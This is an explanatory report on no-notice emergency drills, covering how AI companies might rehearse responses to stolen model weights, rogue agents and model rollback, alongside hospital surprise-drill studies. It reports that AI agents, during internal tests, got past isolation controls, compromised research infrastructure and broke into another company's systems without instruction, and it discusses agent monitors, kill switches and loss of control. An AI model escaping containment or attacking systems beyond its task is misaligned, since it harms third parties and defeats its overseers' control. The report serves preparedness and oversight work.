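# No-notice incident drills at AI companies: stolen weights, rogue agents and emergency rollback

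## What a no-notice drill is and what it can test

A no-notice drill tests an emergency response live, without warning the participants. Hospitals, armed forces and oil companies use such drills to find out how their staff respond on an ordinary day, when they have not just reviewed the emergency plan. AI companies need to prepare for emergencies such as a thief copying a model, a model taking unauthorised actions while working on its own, or a fault in a publicly used model so serious that the company has to withdraw it within hours.

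An on-call engineer at an AI company might be woken at 3 a.m. by an alert that an internal account has been moving very large files for more than an hour. The cause could be an unregistered backup, a theft or a drill. The engineer has to decide alone whether to wake a manager, and first has to find out which manager is on duty. If it is a drill, a few colleagues are timing the response, but the engineer has no way of knowing that.

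### The types of exercise

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) manual *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) gives American exercise planners a shared vocabulary. It is meant for governments, companies and anyone else who prepares for disasters. The programme was still in use in June 2026, when the US government invited comments on its documentation in the Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

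The simplest type is the seminar, essentially a lecture on a plan or policy in which the audience says little. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an emergency and the participants talk through what they would do, without acting on real systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used this format for the federal government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia working through a simulated attack involving an AI system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second tabletop, where AI companies tried out a draft of a joint response playbook.

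In the other types, people act in real time. FEMA defines a drill as a check of one function in one organisation against an existing standard. For example, a drill could test whether the night shift can reach someone with authority to shut off an account, and how fast. In a functional exercise, managers and their staffs run several functions together as the scenario develops, but planners usually simulate the movement of people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, people and equipment actually move, and several organisations often take part. FEMA also lists workshops, which produce a document such as a new procedure, and games, in which teams often compete. It advises organisations to work up from simple exercises to complex ones, though not necessarily in strict order.

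In everyday speech a "no-notice drill" can be any of the live types, so the phrase is wider than FEMA's "drill".

### Degrees of notice

None of these definitions depends on what participants know beforehand, so the amount of warning is a separate choice. For example, the *2016 National Preparedness for Response Exercise Program (PREP) Guidelines*, oil-spill guidance that the U.S. Coast Guard, EPA, PHMSA and BSEE issued for ships, pipelines and oil facilities, list a "Government-Initiated Unannounced Exercise" and classify it as a functional exercise plus a drill.

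In a drill with full notice, everybody knows the date. HSToday's *FEMA to Assess Pennsylvania's Emergency Response Readiness in Nuclear Exercise* gave November 18, 2025, as the date on which FEMA would evaluate the response to a simulated emergency at the Limerick nuclear plant. Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2026) gave only the week of April 27 for a similar exercise at the Peach Bottom plant, although the participants may well have known more than the public did. Some employers tell staff that a drill will come within a certain period, but not the day or what it will involve. *How to Prepare for Drills*, an article in the magazine Security Management, treats this as a middle ground. A no-notice drill comes with no warning at all. Federal planning criteria for nuclear emergencies call for some exercises or drills to be unannounced,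 according to a 2001 notice in the Federal Register.

Security Management counts a drill as no-notice even if the person playing an intruder says on arrival that it is only a drill. The staff know that they are in an exercise, but they have had no chance to prepare. A stricter version withholds that information, so participants must judge for themselves whether the alert is real, as an engineer alerted at 3 a.m. must. This version tests more, but it is also more dangerous because people may do anything in a false emergency that they would do in a real one.

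FEMA's ordinary procedure gives players plenty of notice. Before the start, they attend a briefing, register, put on badges and receive a plan that sets out the objectives. Every message is marked as part of an exercise. A company that copied all of this would reveal the drill before the first alert. It could instead tell all staff, once and in general terms, that surprise drills happen and how to check whether an emergency is real.

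### What surprise adds, and where it fails

An announced exercise gives participants time to prepare that they often wouldn't have in a real emergency. The Federal Highway Administration's *Explanation of No-Notice Incidents*, which deals with evacuations, notes that agencies in such incidents have little chance to activate their procedures early, move equipment into position or warn the public.

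Advance notice can affect staffing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fire bureau in Portland, Oregon kept its stations fully staffed during TOPOFF 4, a 2007 federal terrorism exercise, and paid off-duty firefighters to take part. The bureau also did not participate around the clock, although a real attack would almost certainly have kept its crews working without a break. These arrangements were a sensible way to protect the city during the exercise, but they meant that nobody learned how the bureau would have coped with its normal crews.

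The equivalent at an AI company would be a drill at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday with the head of security at a desk nearby. It would show whether the head of security knows the plan, but not whether an alert reaches anyone on a public holiday, or whether the person who picks up the phone feels entitled to shut down a system that earns money. Advance notice weakens the test of detection most, because people who expect an alert look out for it. It also changes the first decisions people make. Anita Tallarico, a consultant who spoke to Security Management, describes a moment in surprise drills when staff realise that they have no time to look at their emergency plan, even when they know it is a drill.

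Larger exercises are harder to run without notice. Portland worked on TOPOFF 4 for two years and spent more than $10 million, and state and local governments have to budget for their part well in advance. US law requires national exercises to run with "a minimum degree of notice" to those involved, but the Congressional Research Service found that the government's plan provided for only one no-notice exercise among federal agencies in each five-year cycle. A single company can surprise its own staff for far less money, but a drill that also needs cloud providers, police and government departments is hard to run without notice for the same reasons.

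No-notice drills are also a poor way to teach. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a page from one of the agency's courses, requires every drill to have clear plans that staff already know and have trained in. If a company surprises people who have never seen the plan, it learns only that they haven't seen it. Announced drills are much better for staff who were recently trained, because everyone can know their role and practise it.

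No-notice drills are also poorly suited to testing rare strategic decisions, such as whether to tell the public that someone has stolen a model or whether to give up a product for good. These decisions require particular people with time to argue, and an announced exercise can guarantee that those people attend. FEMA likewise assigns strategic and policy questions to discussion-based exercises. Participants in a live drill couldn't carry out the decision anyway, because the company cannot announce a theft that has not happened. A surprise drill can still test whether the chief executive answers the phone.

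A single drill also tests only the people who happen to be on duty, so a good result may reflect one engineer's skill more than the company's readiness.

### One drill from objective to report

A drill begins with an objective, which FEMA says should be specific, measurable and time-limited. In FEMA's sample objective, the staff of the fictional Central City must send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. An AI company's objective might be that, between midnight and 5 a.m., the on-call engineer reaches someone with authority to cut off an account within 30 minutes of an alert, as the incident plan requires.

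The company then appoints a control team, the few people who know about the drill, run it and can stop it. Under FEMA's scheme, the planners do not normally take part as players because they know the scenario. In a surprise drill, the team must be small enough to keep the secret but include someone who can intervene if an unsuspecting colleague is about to call the police.

The control team prepares a timed list of injects. An inject is a piece of scenario information, such as an alert or a phone call, that the team gives participants at a planned moment. The list specifies each inject's apparent sender, recipient, message, expected response and objective. Here the main inject is the 3 a.m. alert. If the engineer has dismissed it by 3:30, a controller delivers a contingency inject by calling as a colleague who has noticed the same transfer. This gives the engineer a second chance and lets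 the drill continue. If the engineer moves faster than the list predicted, the controllers record the time and do not interfere.

Meanwhile, evaluators record who does what and when, using a written guide to the tasks that matter. An observer sitting beside the engineer would reveal the drill, so in this case the evaluators would have to rely largely on call records, chat messages and system logs. The people who design an exercise typically also evaluate it, which the Congressional Research Service criticised because it may lead to generous scoring. The control team also needs a way to pause or cancel the drill if a real emergency breaks out.

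Right after the drill, the players meet for what FEMA calls a hotwash, to discuss what went well and badly while they still remember it. The controllers and evaluators hold a separate debrief. The evaluators reconstruct what happened and look for causes. Suppose the engineer needed 40 minutes to reach anyone because the first number on the on-call list belonged to a manager who had left the company. The after-action report, a written account of the drill's findings, would record the delay, its cause and the fix, with an owner and a deadline. For example, the head of operations might have until the end of the month to connect the on-call list to the staff directory.

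A drill can identify problems that nobody then fixes. A hurricane exercise in July 2004, "Hurricane Pam", identified many of the problems that followed when Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service, emergency managers had reportedly not worked the findings into their plans, and officials argued that they had lacked the money to do so.

### Three emergencies at an AI company

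Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these millions or billions of numbers until they capture the patterns in a set of examples, according to a Cisco blog post on incident response. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the owner's permission. A theft cannot be undone, because the thief still has the file after the company closes the route and replaces every password. The company can then only prevent a second theft, establish what was taken and warn those who need to know.

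An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as code, web access and credentials. Rogue agent behaviour is any action by an agent outside what its operators authorised, whatever the cause, including a misunderstood instruction or a hidden goal. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI agents working on an assigned exercise broke into another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had instructed them to attack it. In such an emergency, the agent may still be acting while responders read the logs.

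Loss of control is the graver term, and experts disagree about what it covers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ even on whether control can be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for recovery, while the International AI Safety Report implies that there is no clear path back. The Apollo researchers propose three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. A broad definition is more useful for planning drills, one that covers any AI system operating outside anyone's effective control, whether temporarily or permanently. A company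 can rehearse its response to a deviation, and probably to the first hours of a bounded loss, but a strict loss leaves no response to rehearse.

Rollback means replacing a deployed model with an earlier version, or withdrawing it. Unlike a theft or a rogue agent, a rollback is the company's own action, taken when it chooses and reversible later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes restricting or revoking access to a model as one way a company can respond to an emergency. It cites a minor precedent from February 2024, when Google paused its Gemini model's generation of images of people after a problem with the content came to light. The hard part is deciding to do it, since customers may have built their own products on the model. A rollback can also be used to stop a rogue agent, but it does nothing about stolen weights.

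### The two clocks

Two intervals make such different emergencies comparable. Time to detect runs from the start of an incident to its recognition, and time to contain runs from recognition to the end of further harm. Here are invented times for the 3 a.m. alert, supposing that it was real:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:40 | An intruder starts copying files |
| 03:00 | The alert reaches the engineer's phone |
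| 03:20 | The engineer concludes that this is a real incident |
| 03:40 | The engineer reaches a manager with authority to act |
| 03:55 | The manager orders the account's access cut |
| 04:05 | The last transfer stops |

The time to detect is 100 minutes and the time to contain is 45. Detection ended at 03:20, when the engineer recognized the incident, 20 minutes after the alert. A company that stopped the detection clock at the alert would report 80 minutes, understating its detection time by leaving out the 20 minutes the engineer spent unsure.

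In a real theft, investigators may have to work out the starting time weeks later. In a drill, the control team knows it to the second, but only if the team actually starts something at 01:40, such as a transfer of harmless dummy files that the monitoring system should detect. If the team instead sends the alert by hand at 03:00, the preceding 80 minutes of the incident are invented, and the drill times people's response but doesn't test the monitoring.

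The clocks also matter differently in each emergency. If the thief had the complete weights by 02:30, containing the breach in five minutes rather than 45 makes no difference to that copy. With a rogue agent, the second clock runs until the first suspicious process and everything else the agent started have stopped. In a rollback, the first clock starts when the faulty model reaches its first user, and the second stops when the last user no longer receives it. The company may spend much of the time in between arguing about whether the fault is bad enough to justify a rollback.

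## What AI companies disclose about their emergency exercises

No AI company appears to have published an account of a no-notice drill. Companies publish safety policies, describe some of their emergency tools and report some real incidents. Public evidence of how a company would handle an unexpected emergency is limited to these documents, press reports and one survey that asked directly about drills.

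### The survey question

The survey appears in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies for this edition, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. The institute lists no answers from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI.

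One question asked which parts of an emergency response capability each company had in place. Z.ai ticked all five. OpenAI chose "Other" and wrote a description of its arrangements, which covers some of the same ground:

| Element in the survey | Z.ai | OpenAI's written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, and successfully tested this in the past 12 months, including on internal deployments | Ticked | Can roll back worldwide, and did so in 2025 |
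| Can quickly tighten safeguards or restrict abilities such as web browsing worldwide, and successfully tested this in the past 12 months | Ticked | Can restrict tools and other functions; mentions no test |
| Held at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past 12 months | Ticked | Mentions none |
| Has a written plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster | Ticked | Has formal plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations |
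| Has a 24-hour communication protocol and government contacts for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats | Ticked | Mentions none |

Anthropic also chose "Other", but gave only links to its safety policy, compliance framework and transparency pages. Google DeepMind and Meta appear to have left the question blank, although both answered other questions in the same part of the survey. They could have ticked "None of the above", so a blank should not be read as a "no".

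Z.ai is the only one of the five companies that claims to have held a live drill. It may well have held a thorough one, but outsiders can't tell what happened in it because Z.ai ticked the survey's boxes without adding any details. Z.ai also said elsewhere in the survey that it had not yet published an official safety framework. The institute credited the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but gave it a D- overall.

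OpenAI did more than tick a box. It gave a real example, its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. The example shows that the rollback mechanism worked at least once, but not how the company would cope with a different model or at night. In its answer, OpenAI also doesn't say how long the rollback took.

The answers are harder to interpret because the question's first option combines an ability, a 12-hour limit and a recent test that included internal deployments. No option describes a company that has rehearsed withdrawing a model from its customers but not from its own staff. That difference matters a lot if an AI agent is misbehaving inside the company, because cutting off customers would leave the agent running.

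The third option is ambiguous. "Full live" seems to exclude a tabletop exercise, but the institute wrote "drill/simulation", and companies may draw the line between a tabletop exercise and a simulation in different places. None of the options covers whether participants were warned in advance. Z.ai could truthfully have ticked the box for an exercise that every participant had known about for a month. The institute also didn't ask what emergency the company rehearsed, who evaluated the response or how long it took. It would be more useful to ask how many live exercises in the past year began without warning to the responders, and how long they took to detect and contain the incident in each.

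The index also raises doubts about who can make decisions in an emergency. The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and noted that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority. These criticisms concern governance on paper, but they would matter during an overnight incident, when an engineer needs someone who is allowed to act. A drill would quickly show whether staff know who that person is.

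### Grades for public documents

Other assessments rely on what companies have published, which makes them weaker evidence about emergencies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* recorded "No public control plan found" for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute did find promises that depended on future models. Anthropic had promised that, once AI could fully automate the work of junior AI researchers, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk.

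Neither promise amounts to a containment plan, meaning a company's written steps for restricting or shutting down an AI system that acts against its operators. An engineer could not use either one to find out whom to call or which credentials to revoke. But the institute's entry covers only public documents. Either company could have had a detailed unpublished plan, so a low disclosure score does not prove that no plan exists. Publishing an excellent plan also does not guarantee that the night shift has read it.

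The same caution applies to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a much larger scoring exercise. It rates companies' published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which draw on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Its 780 scores, enough for 12 companies, each come with reasons and supporting quotations. Readers can therefore check a score against the company's own words, which is a strength, but the scores are based only on what companies wrote in their frameworks.

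FEMA evaluates exercises at nuclear plants such as Limerick and Peach Bottom, where its staff can watch people respond. This is a tougher test than grading an AI company's framework, which describes only what the company intends to do.

Some companies have no published framework to grade. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published policies as of December 2025, and Z.ai is not one of them.

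### A 30-minute rule that a drill could test

The most specific public information about an emergency response concerns OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the system alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

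This is a good rule for an emergency because responders know in advance what to do when they are unsure. The engineer in the 3 a.m. example spent 20 minutes deciding whether the alert was real and another 20 minutes reaching a manager. Under OpenAI's rule, doubt alone would be a reason to pause the agent when the half hour ran out. A control team could also test the rule in a drill by starting a harmless agent that imitates a suspicious pattern, letting the ordinary alert go out, and checking whether the responders pause the agent in time.

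OpenAI has also said that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face in July 2026. That may be right, but replaying old logs through a new monitor can't settle whether the people paged would have understood the alert, believed it and stopped the agents. A surprise drill could at least show what the current team does with a similar page.

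Axios reported that Anthropic was concentrating more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described automated monitoring for sabotage and other misbehaviour. Tests of a monitor are essential for the time to detect an incident but contribute little to the time to contain it, which also depends on people, phones and permissions.

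### The exercises on the public record

The publicly known exercises are mostly discussions. CISA's two tabletop exercises, the first in 2024, were useful for learning who would call whom across organisations, but they could not show whether a company would notice an attack or how quickly it could stop one.

Curi (2026) reported in an October Axios article, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

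The planning included working through worst cases, but it focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives hoped to shape the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. The executives assumed that Democrats would move fast to restrict AI but would run into difficulties, including the economy's dependence on AI investment and the number of powerful models that anyone can already download.

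A company has good reason to prepare for angry legislators, because it would have to answer them within hours of a disaster, and executives who had never considered the questions would answer badly. But this planning starts too late to prepare the company for the disaster itself. By the "day after", the agent has already done its damage or the thief already has the weights. Nothing in the report suggests that the executives practised detecting or containing a rogue agent or a theft.

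An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a little more detail, saying the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The spokesperson didn't call these tabletop exercises, but the description fits the definition closely. Anthropic declined to comment. In the survey, OpenAI described tools, plans and on-call staff. It didn't mention live drills there or to Axios, though it may hold them, including surprise ones.

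### Laws and voluntary commitments

A company can meet every incident-reporting deadline without ever holding a drill, because the deadlines start only after something has happened, usually once the company knows about it. But a drill can reveal problems that would cause the company to miss a deadline, such as engineers containing an incident without realising that the lawyers need to hear about it. A surprise drill can therefore include reporting as a task. Staff decide whether the event is reportable, write the notice and give it to the control team, which makes sure that it isn't sent outside the company.

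California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, is a binding law on advanced AI. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi et al. (2026) examine how the state should implement the law and expect its choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The Future of Life Institute counts the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among companies' voluntary commitments, alongside the promises made in Seoul.

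The White House has also relied on voluntary commitments, including the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which it released with leading AI companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards an industry standard for self-regulation, but argues that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. A requirement to hold live drills would fit naturally in such a standard. An outside auditor could then ask for the timings and the after-action report, and check whether the company had made the fixes.

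Companies' policies on telling governments about danger vary widely. The Future of Life Institute asked whether each company had a written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when safety tests showed that a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had none. Z.ai said its policy required prompt notice to a regulator. Google DeepMind quoted its safety framework, which says it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The question was about test results, so the answers don't establish what these companies would do after a theft or breach, when legal duties may also apply. But they suggest that staff at some companies would have to decide during the emergency whether to contact the government at all.

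An emergency can begin with a government order. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such an order involves two of the survey's five elements, because someone at the company must be available to receive and verify it, and someone else must be able to withdraw the model. A company could rehearse both with a controller playing the official, although it would need to prevent a worried employee from contacting the real department.

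### Secrecy and publication

Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet about drills. An after-action report lists weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. If it revealed that nobody had answered the security team's phone between 2 and 4 a.m., a thief could plan to strike during those hours. Publishing a schedule of surprise drills would give staff advance notice. The survey contains hints of how companies think about disclosure. Google DeepMind makes its sharing of information with governments subject to confidentiality, security and the protection of proprietary information. Z.ai said that it kept its plan for controlling highly advanced AI internal because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained.

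Publication could also make the drills worse. A company that expects journalists and customers to read its results has an incentive to choose an easy scenario, run it on a weekday afternoon and report a success. Drills that staff are likely to fail are the most valuable, but managers will order fewer of them if each failure becomes a headline. This is probably a more serious objection than the risk of helping attackers, because a company can leave sensitive details out of a report, but any account of a failed drill is likely to embarrass it.

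Even so, these arguments do not justify publishing nothing. A company could wait until it had fixed the problems and then publish a few lines, as in this invented example: "In March we held a no-notice drill at night to test the withdrawal of a public model. The on-call team reached a decision-maker in 50 minutes, against a target of 30. We have made three of the four resulting fixes." This would tell a thief almost nothing, but it would show customers, regulators and competitors' security teams that the company tests itself under realistic conditions and acts on the results.

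In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper on cybersecurity, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got past controls meant to isolate them during internal tests and had compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It used the episode to argue for stronger security standards across the industry and for applying the lessons to monitoring and incident response. A company that can publish an account of a real breach for the sake of its lessons can also publish the date and outcome of a drill that harmed nobody.

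Outsiders would still need a way to check what a company published. Employees could provide one check, since they know whether a drill described as live was only a meeting. In the Future of Life Institute survey, Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy explicitly covered discrepancies between public claims and internal practices. OpenAI did not select that option, but it did select violations of its public safety framework and pressure to suppress safety concerns. An outside assessor with access to the full after-action report would be a better check, because this would not depend on an employee being willing to take a risk. The company could give the assessor the sensitive details and publish only the short version.

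The short version has to include how much notice staff had. Otherwise a company that took 20 minutes to respond in an announced exercise would look better prepared than one that took 50 minutes in an unannounced exercise at 3 a.m., and companies would have a reason to stop holding surprise drills.

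## Hospitals: surprise mass-casualty tests and mystery patients

Hospitals have published far more about surprise drills than AI companies have. Two American programmes took nearly opposite approaches. One ran a 75-minute test of a whole hospital's response to a simulated bombing. The other sent actors posing as patients with signs of a dangerous infection into emergency departments across New York City and timed how long staff took to give them a mask and a separate room.

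### A 75-minute test of a whole hospital

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, developed the bombing exercise for the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department, which commissioned it because the usual exercises revealed too little. *Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness* (Waxman, Chan and colleagues, 2017) describes those exercises as highly choreographed and held on dates everyone knew beforehand. Some used volunteers made up with fake wounds, which added realism but tended to limit the number of casualties. Few collected quantitative data. After a real bombing or train crash, staff have to act before they know how many people are hurt.

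RAND set four rules for the exercise. It had to surprise the staff, run in real time and give them no more information than they would have in a real incident. It could not endanger patients or burden hospitals so heavily that none would agree to it. Outside assessors would run it, because they could keep it secret more easily and judge more objectively. The staff would get immediate feedback on clearly defined measures.

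The hospital's leaders agree to a one-week window for the exercise. Only one employee, the "trusted insider", knows the exact time. This employee forms the control team with four visiting assessors, who are doctors, nurses or ambulance staff with no ties to the hospital. On the day, two assessors go to the command centre, which is still empty. The other two walk into the emergency department through the public entrance, ask for the nurse or doctor in charge, and explain that an exercise is about to begin. Once the staff agree to take part, an assessor starts the clock and reads the scenario: "A bombing has occurred at a nearby building. Many casualties are expected."

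The casualties exist only on paper, in one-line descriptions such as "Walking around, facial lacerations". The staff sort them into red (needs intensive care), yellow (needs an ordinary ward bed) and green (can walk and needs no bed). The default is 250 casualties, and the percentages in the manual, ASPR's *Hospital Surge Evaluation Tool* (2014), give roughly this schedule:

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
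| 0 | An assessor reads the scenario; staff should open the command centre and start freeing beds |
| 15 | First list: 20 casualties, nearly all green |
| 30 | Second list: 55 casualties |
| 45 | Third list: 85 casualties |
| 60 | Fourth list: 90 casualties, almost half of them red or yellow |
| 75 | The exercise ends and everyone meets for the debrief |

The main measure is "immediate bed availability", the number of treatment spaces in the emergency department minus the number of red and yellow patients there. Suppose a department has 40 spaces and 30 such patients when the assessors arrive, so the figure starts at 10. About 80 of the 250 casualties are red or yellow, so it would fall to minus 70 if nobody left. To keep it from falling below zero, the hospital has to find 70 inpatient beds in 75 minutes or open new treatment space.

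An assessor counts a patient as moved only when staff name a location precise enough for a porter to find. Saying that they would send patients upstairs doesn't count. This is probably the cleverest part of the design, because an outsider can check a specific location on the spot.

### What the pilots found

The paper's abstract mentions nine pilot hospitals, but its text describes only seven: two urban academic hospitals that tried an early version, and five hospitals of various kinds that tried a redesigned one. RAND promised all of them that it would keep no records of individual performance, so there are no published scores and the share of hospitals that coped is unknown.

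In almost every test, the emergency department and the command centre lost track of what the other was doing. The command centre rarely knew how many patients had arrived, and was often slow to tell the department that it had found beds. Emergency department staff often felt that they were on their own. The rule about naming a bed exposed the problem quickly, because patients piled up on the list whenever the two teams stopped communicating. Waxman and colleagues did not think that the artificial setting explained the failure, or that poor computer systems were its only cause.

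The pilots also showed that assessors did not follow the exercise's instructions. RAND first added detail to the manual, which made matters worse. The assessors were capable and motivated, but they could not absorb a complicated procedure from a document and then explain it to busy strangers. RAND then replaced most of the paper with spreadsheets that ran a clock, showed each assessor what to do next and supplied short scripts to read word for word. Assessors still kept paraphrasing the scripts, often wrongly, so RAND had to adjust the wording.

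Hospital administrators disliked the surprise. Several hospitals declined to take part, and some of those that accepted were anxious beforehand. Later federal exercises gradually dropped it. ASPR's *Coalition Surge Test* (2017), a follow-on for groups of hospitals, kept the exact date secret, partly to discourage hospitals from putting the "A-team" on duty. But it gave the hospitals chosen for a simulated evacuation 60 minutes' warning. A new exercise replaced both tests in the federal programme from July 2021. According to ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has no requirement for low or no notice, and it is "not possible to fail". ASPR sensibly ruled out failure so that hospitals would pick hard scenarios rather than ones that guarantee full marks. But a hospital can now meet the exercise requirement with its best people forewarned and on duty, which is much the same problem RAND set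 out to solve.

### Mystery patients in New York

New York City began its drills in response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The city asked 55 hospitals to report on surprise drills in which an actor arrived with symptoms and a travel history that suggested Ebola. *Use of Unannounced "Mystery Patient" Drills to Assess Hospital Emergency Departments* (Daver, Foote and Quinn, 2016) reported that 45 hospitals did so and that the median time from entry to isolation was nine minutes. But the hospitals designed and documented their drills differently, which limited what the city could learn from comparing them.

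The next series used standard scenarios and a standard evaluation form. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 drills between December 2015 and May 2016 at 49 of the 50 hospitals the city had invited. In 53 drills, the actor had a fake measles rash and reported a fever and a trip to Europe. In the other 42, the actor reported a fever, breathing problems and a recent trip to the Middle East, which together could mean Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a severe viral infection. At most two employees at each hospital knew about the drill. An evaluator entered separately and noted the times. The hospital passed if its staff masked and isolated the actor.

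Hospitals passed 74 of the 95 drills (78%). The median time from entry to masking was 1.5 minutes (range 0 to 47), and the median time to isolation was 8.5 minutes (range 1 to 57). The masking median leaves out the 11 drills in which the actor never got a mask, and the isolation median leaves out the 19 in which staff never isolated the actor, so both would look worse if they included those failures.

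Staff also skipped steps that did not count towards a pass. Only 36% cleaned their hands. In the 76 drills that got as far as isolation, staff put a warning sign outside the room 70% of the time and wore the recommended protective equipment 74% of the time.

The most useful result was that staff who asked about recent travel were far more likely to isolate the patient. They masked and isolated the actor in 71 of the 81 drills in which they asked (88%), but in only 3 of the 14 in which they didn't (21%). The drills can't prove that asking led staff to isolate the actor, since careful staff may be more likely to do both. Still, asking takes almost no effort. Mary Foote, who led the work, recalled in an interview, *'Mystery Patient Drills' Test Hospital Readiness* (2017), that colleagues had phoned her in the months after the epidemic to ask whether they could stop. Asked about the hospitals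 that had failed a drill, she said that "it only takes one miss" to spread an infection.

### A scenario that the checklist did not cover

A new series of drills in the first half of 2026 left out the travel clue. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports 73 drills at 69 emergency departments, outpatient clinics and urgent care centres in New York, New Jersey and the U.S. Virgin Islands. The actor played a patient with a fever, a cough and one pink eye who had recently tried to rescue a sick duck in Central Park, all of which pointed to bird flu. The actor replied "Does a sick bird count?" if anyone asked about contact with sick people.

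| | Emergency departments, 2015–16 | Emergency departments, 2026 | All facilities, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills | 95 | 42 | 73 |
| Staff masked the actor | 88% | 86% | 82% |
| Staff isolated the actor | 80% | 57% | 71% |
| Staff did both | 78% | 55% | 60% |
| Median time to masking | 1.5 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Median time to isolation | 8.5 min | 9.5 min | 11 min |

The fall from 78% to 55% does not show that emergency departments got worse. The hospitals were different and had volunteered, and the new scenario was probably harder. The new testing also ran partly during the winter flu season, when coughs and fevers are common.

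Somebody asked about travel in 80% of the drills, but only 10% of facilities asked at check-in about contact with sick or dead animals. The travel question would have identified the earlier actors but was no help with this one. If the organisers had repeated the measles scenario, they might have recorded a good score and missed this gap in screening.

The organisers of the new series used the 2016 medians to set targets of one minute to masking and ten minutes to isolation. Among the drills in which staff took a given step and someone recorded the time, fewer than half met the target for that step. Clinicians wore all the recommended protective equipment in only a quarter of the drills in which they saw the actor. These results may overstate the facilities' readiness, because some staff may have learned of the drill beforehand and each facility's coordinator had received a page of information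 about bird flu.

### One deep test or many small ones

The New York drills produced rates because the city repeated almost the same task 95 times and defined a pass the same way each time. If the drills were independent, the 78% pass rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Repetition also showed how much waiting times varied. The median was 8.5 minutes, but one actor playing a patient with a suspected infection waited 57.

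RAND's pilots could not have produced anything similar, even if RAND had kept the scores. It changed the exercise after each pilot, and each run would have yielded one graph of bed availability for one hospital on one day. A bad result could have come from a poor plan or just an unusually bad day. A single large exercise can produce percentages. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* reports that staff at Heidelberg University Hospital sorted 91 simulated casualties and put 75.4% in the right category. But all 91 decisions came from the same exercise, so the figure is little evidence of how another shift would have done.

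New York's drills gave a good estimate of the citywide pass rate but could not pick out the weak hospitals. In about two drills per hospital, 19 of the 49 hospitals (39%) failed at least once. If every hospital had the same 78% chance of passing each drill, the share failing at least one of two would also be 39% (1 − 0.78²), so the figure doesn't show that two-fifths of the hospitals were badly prepared.

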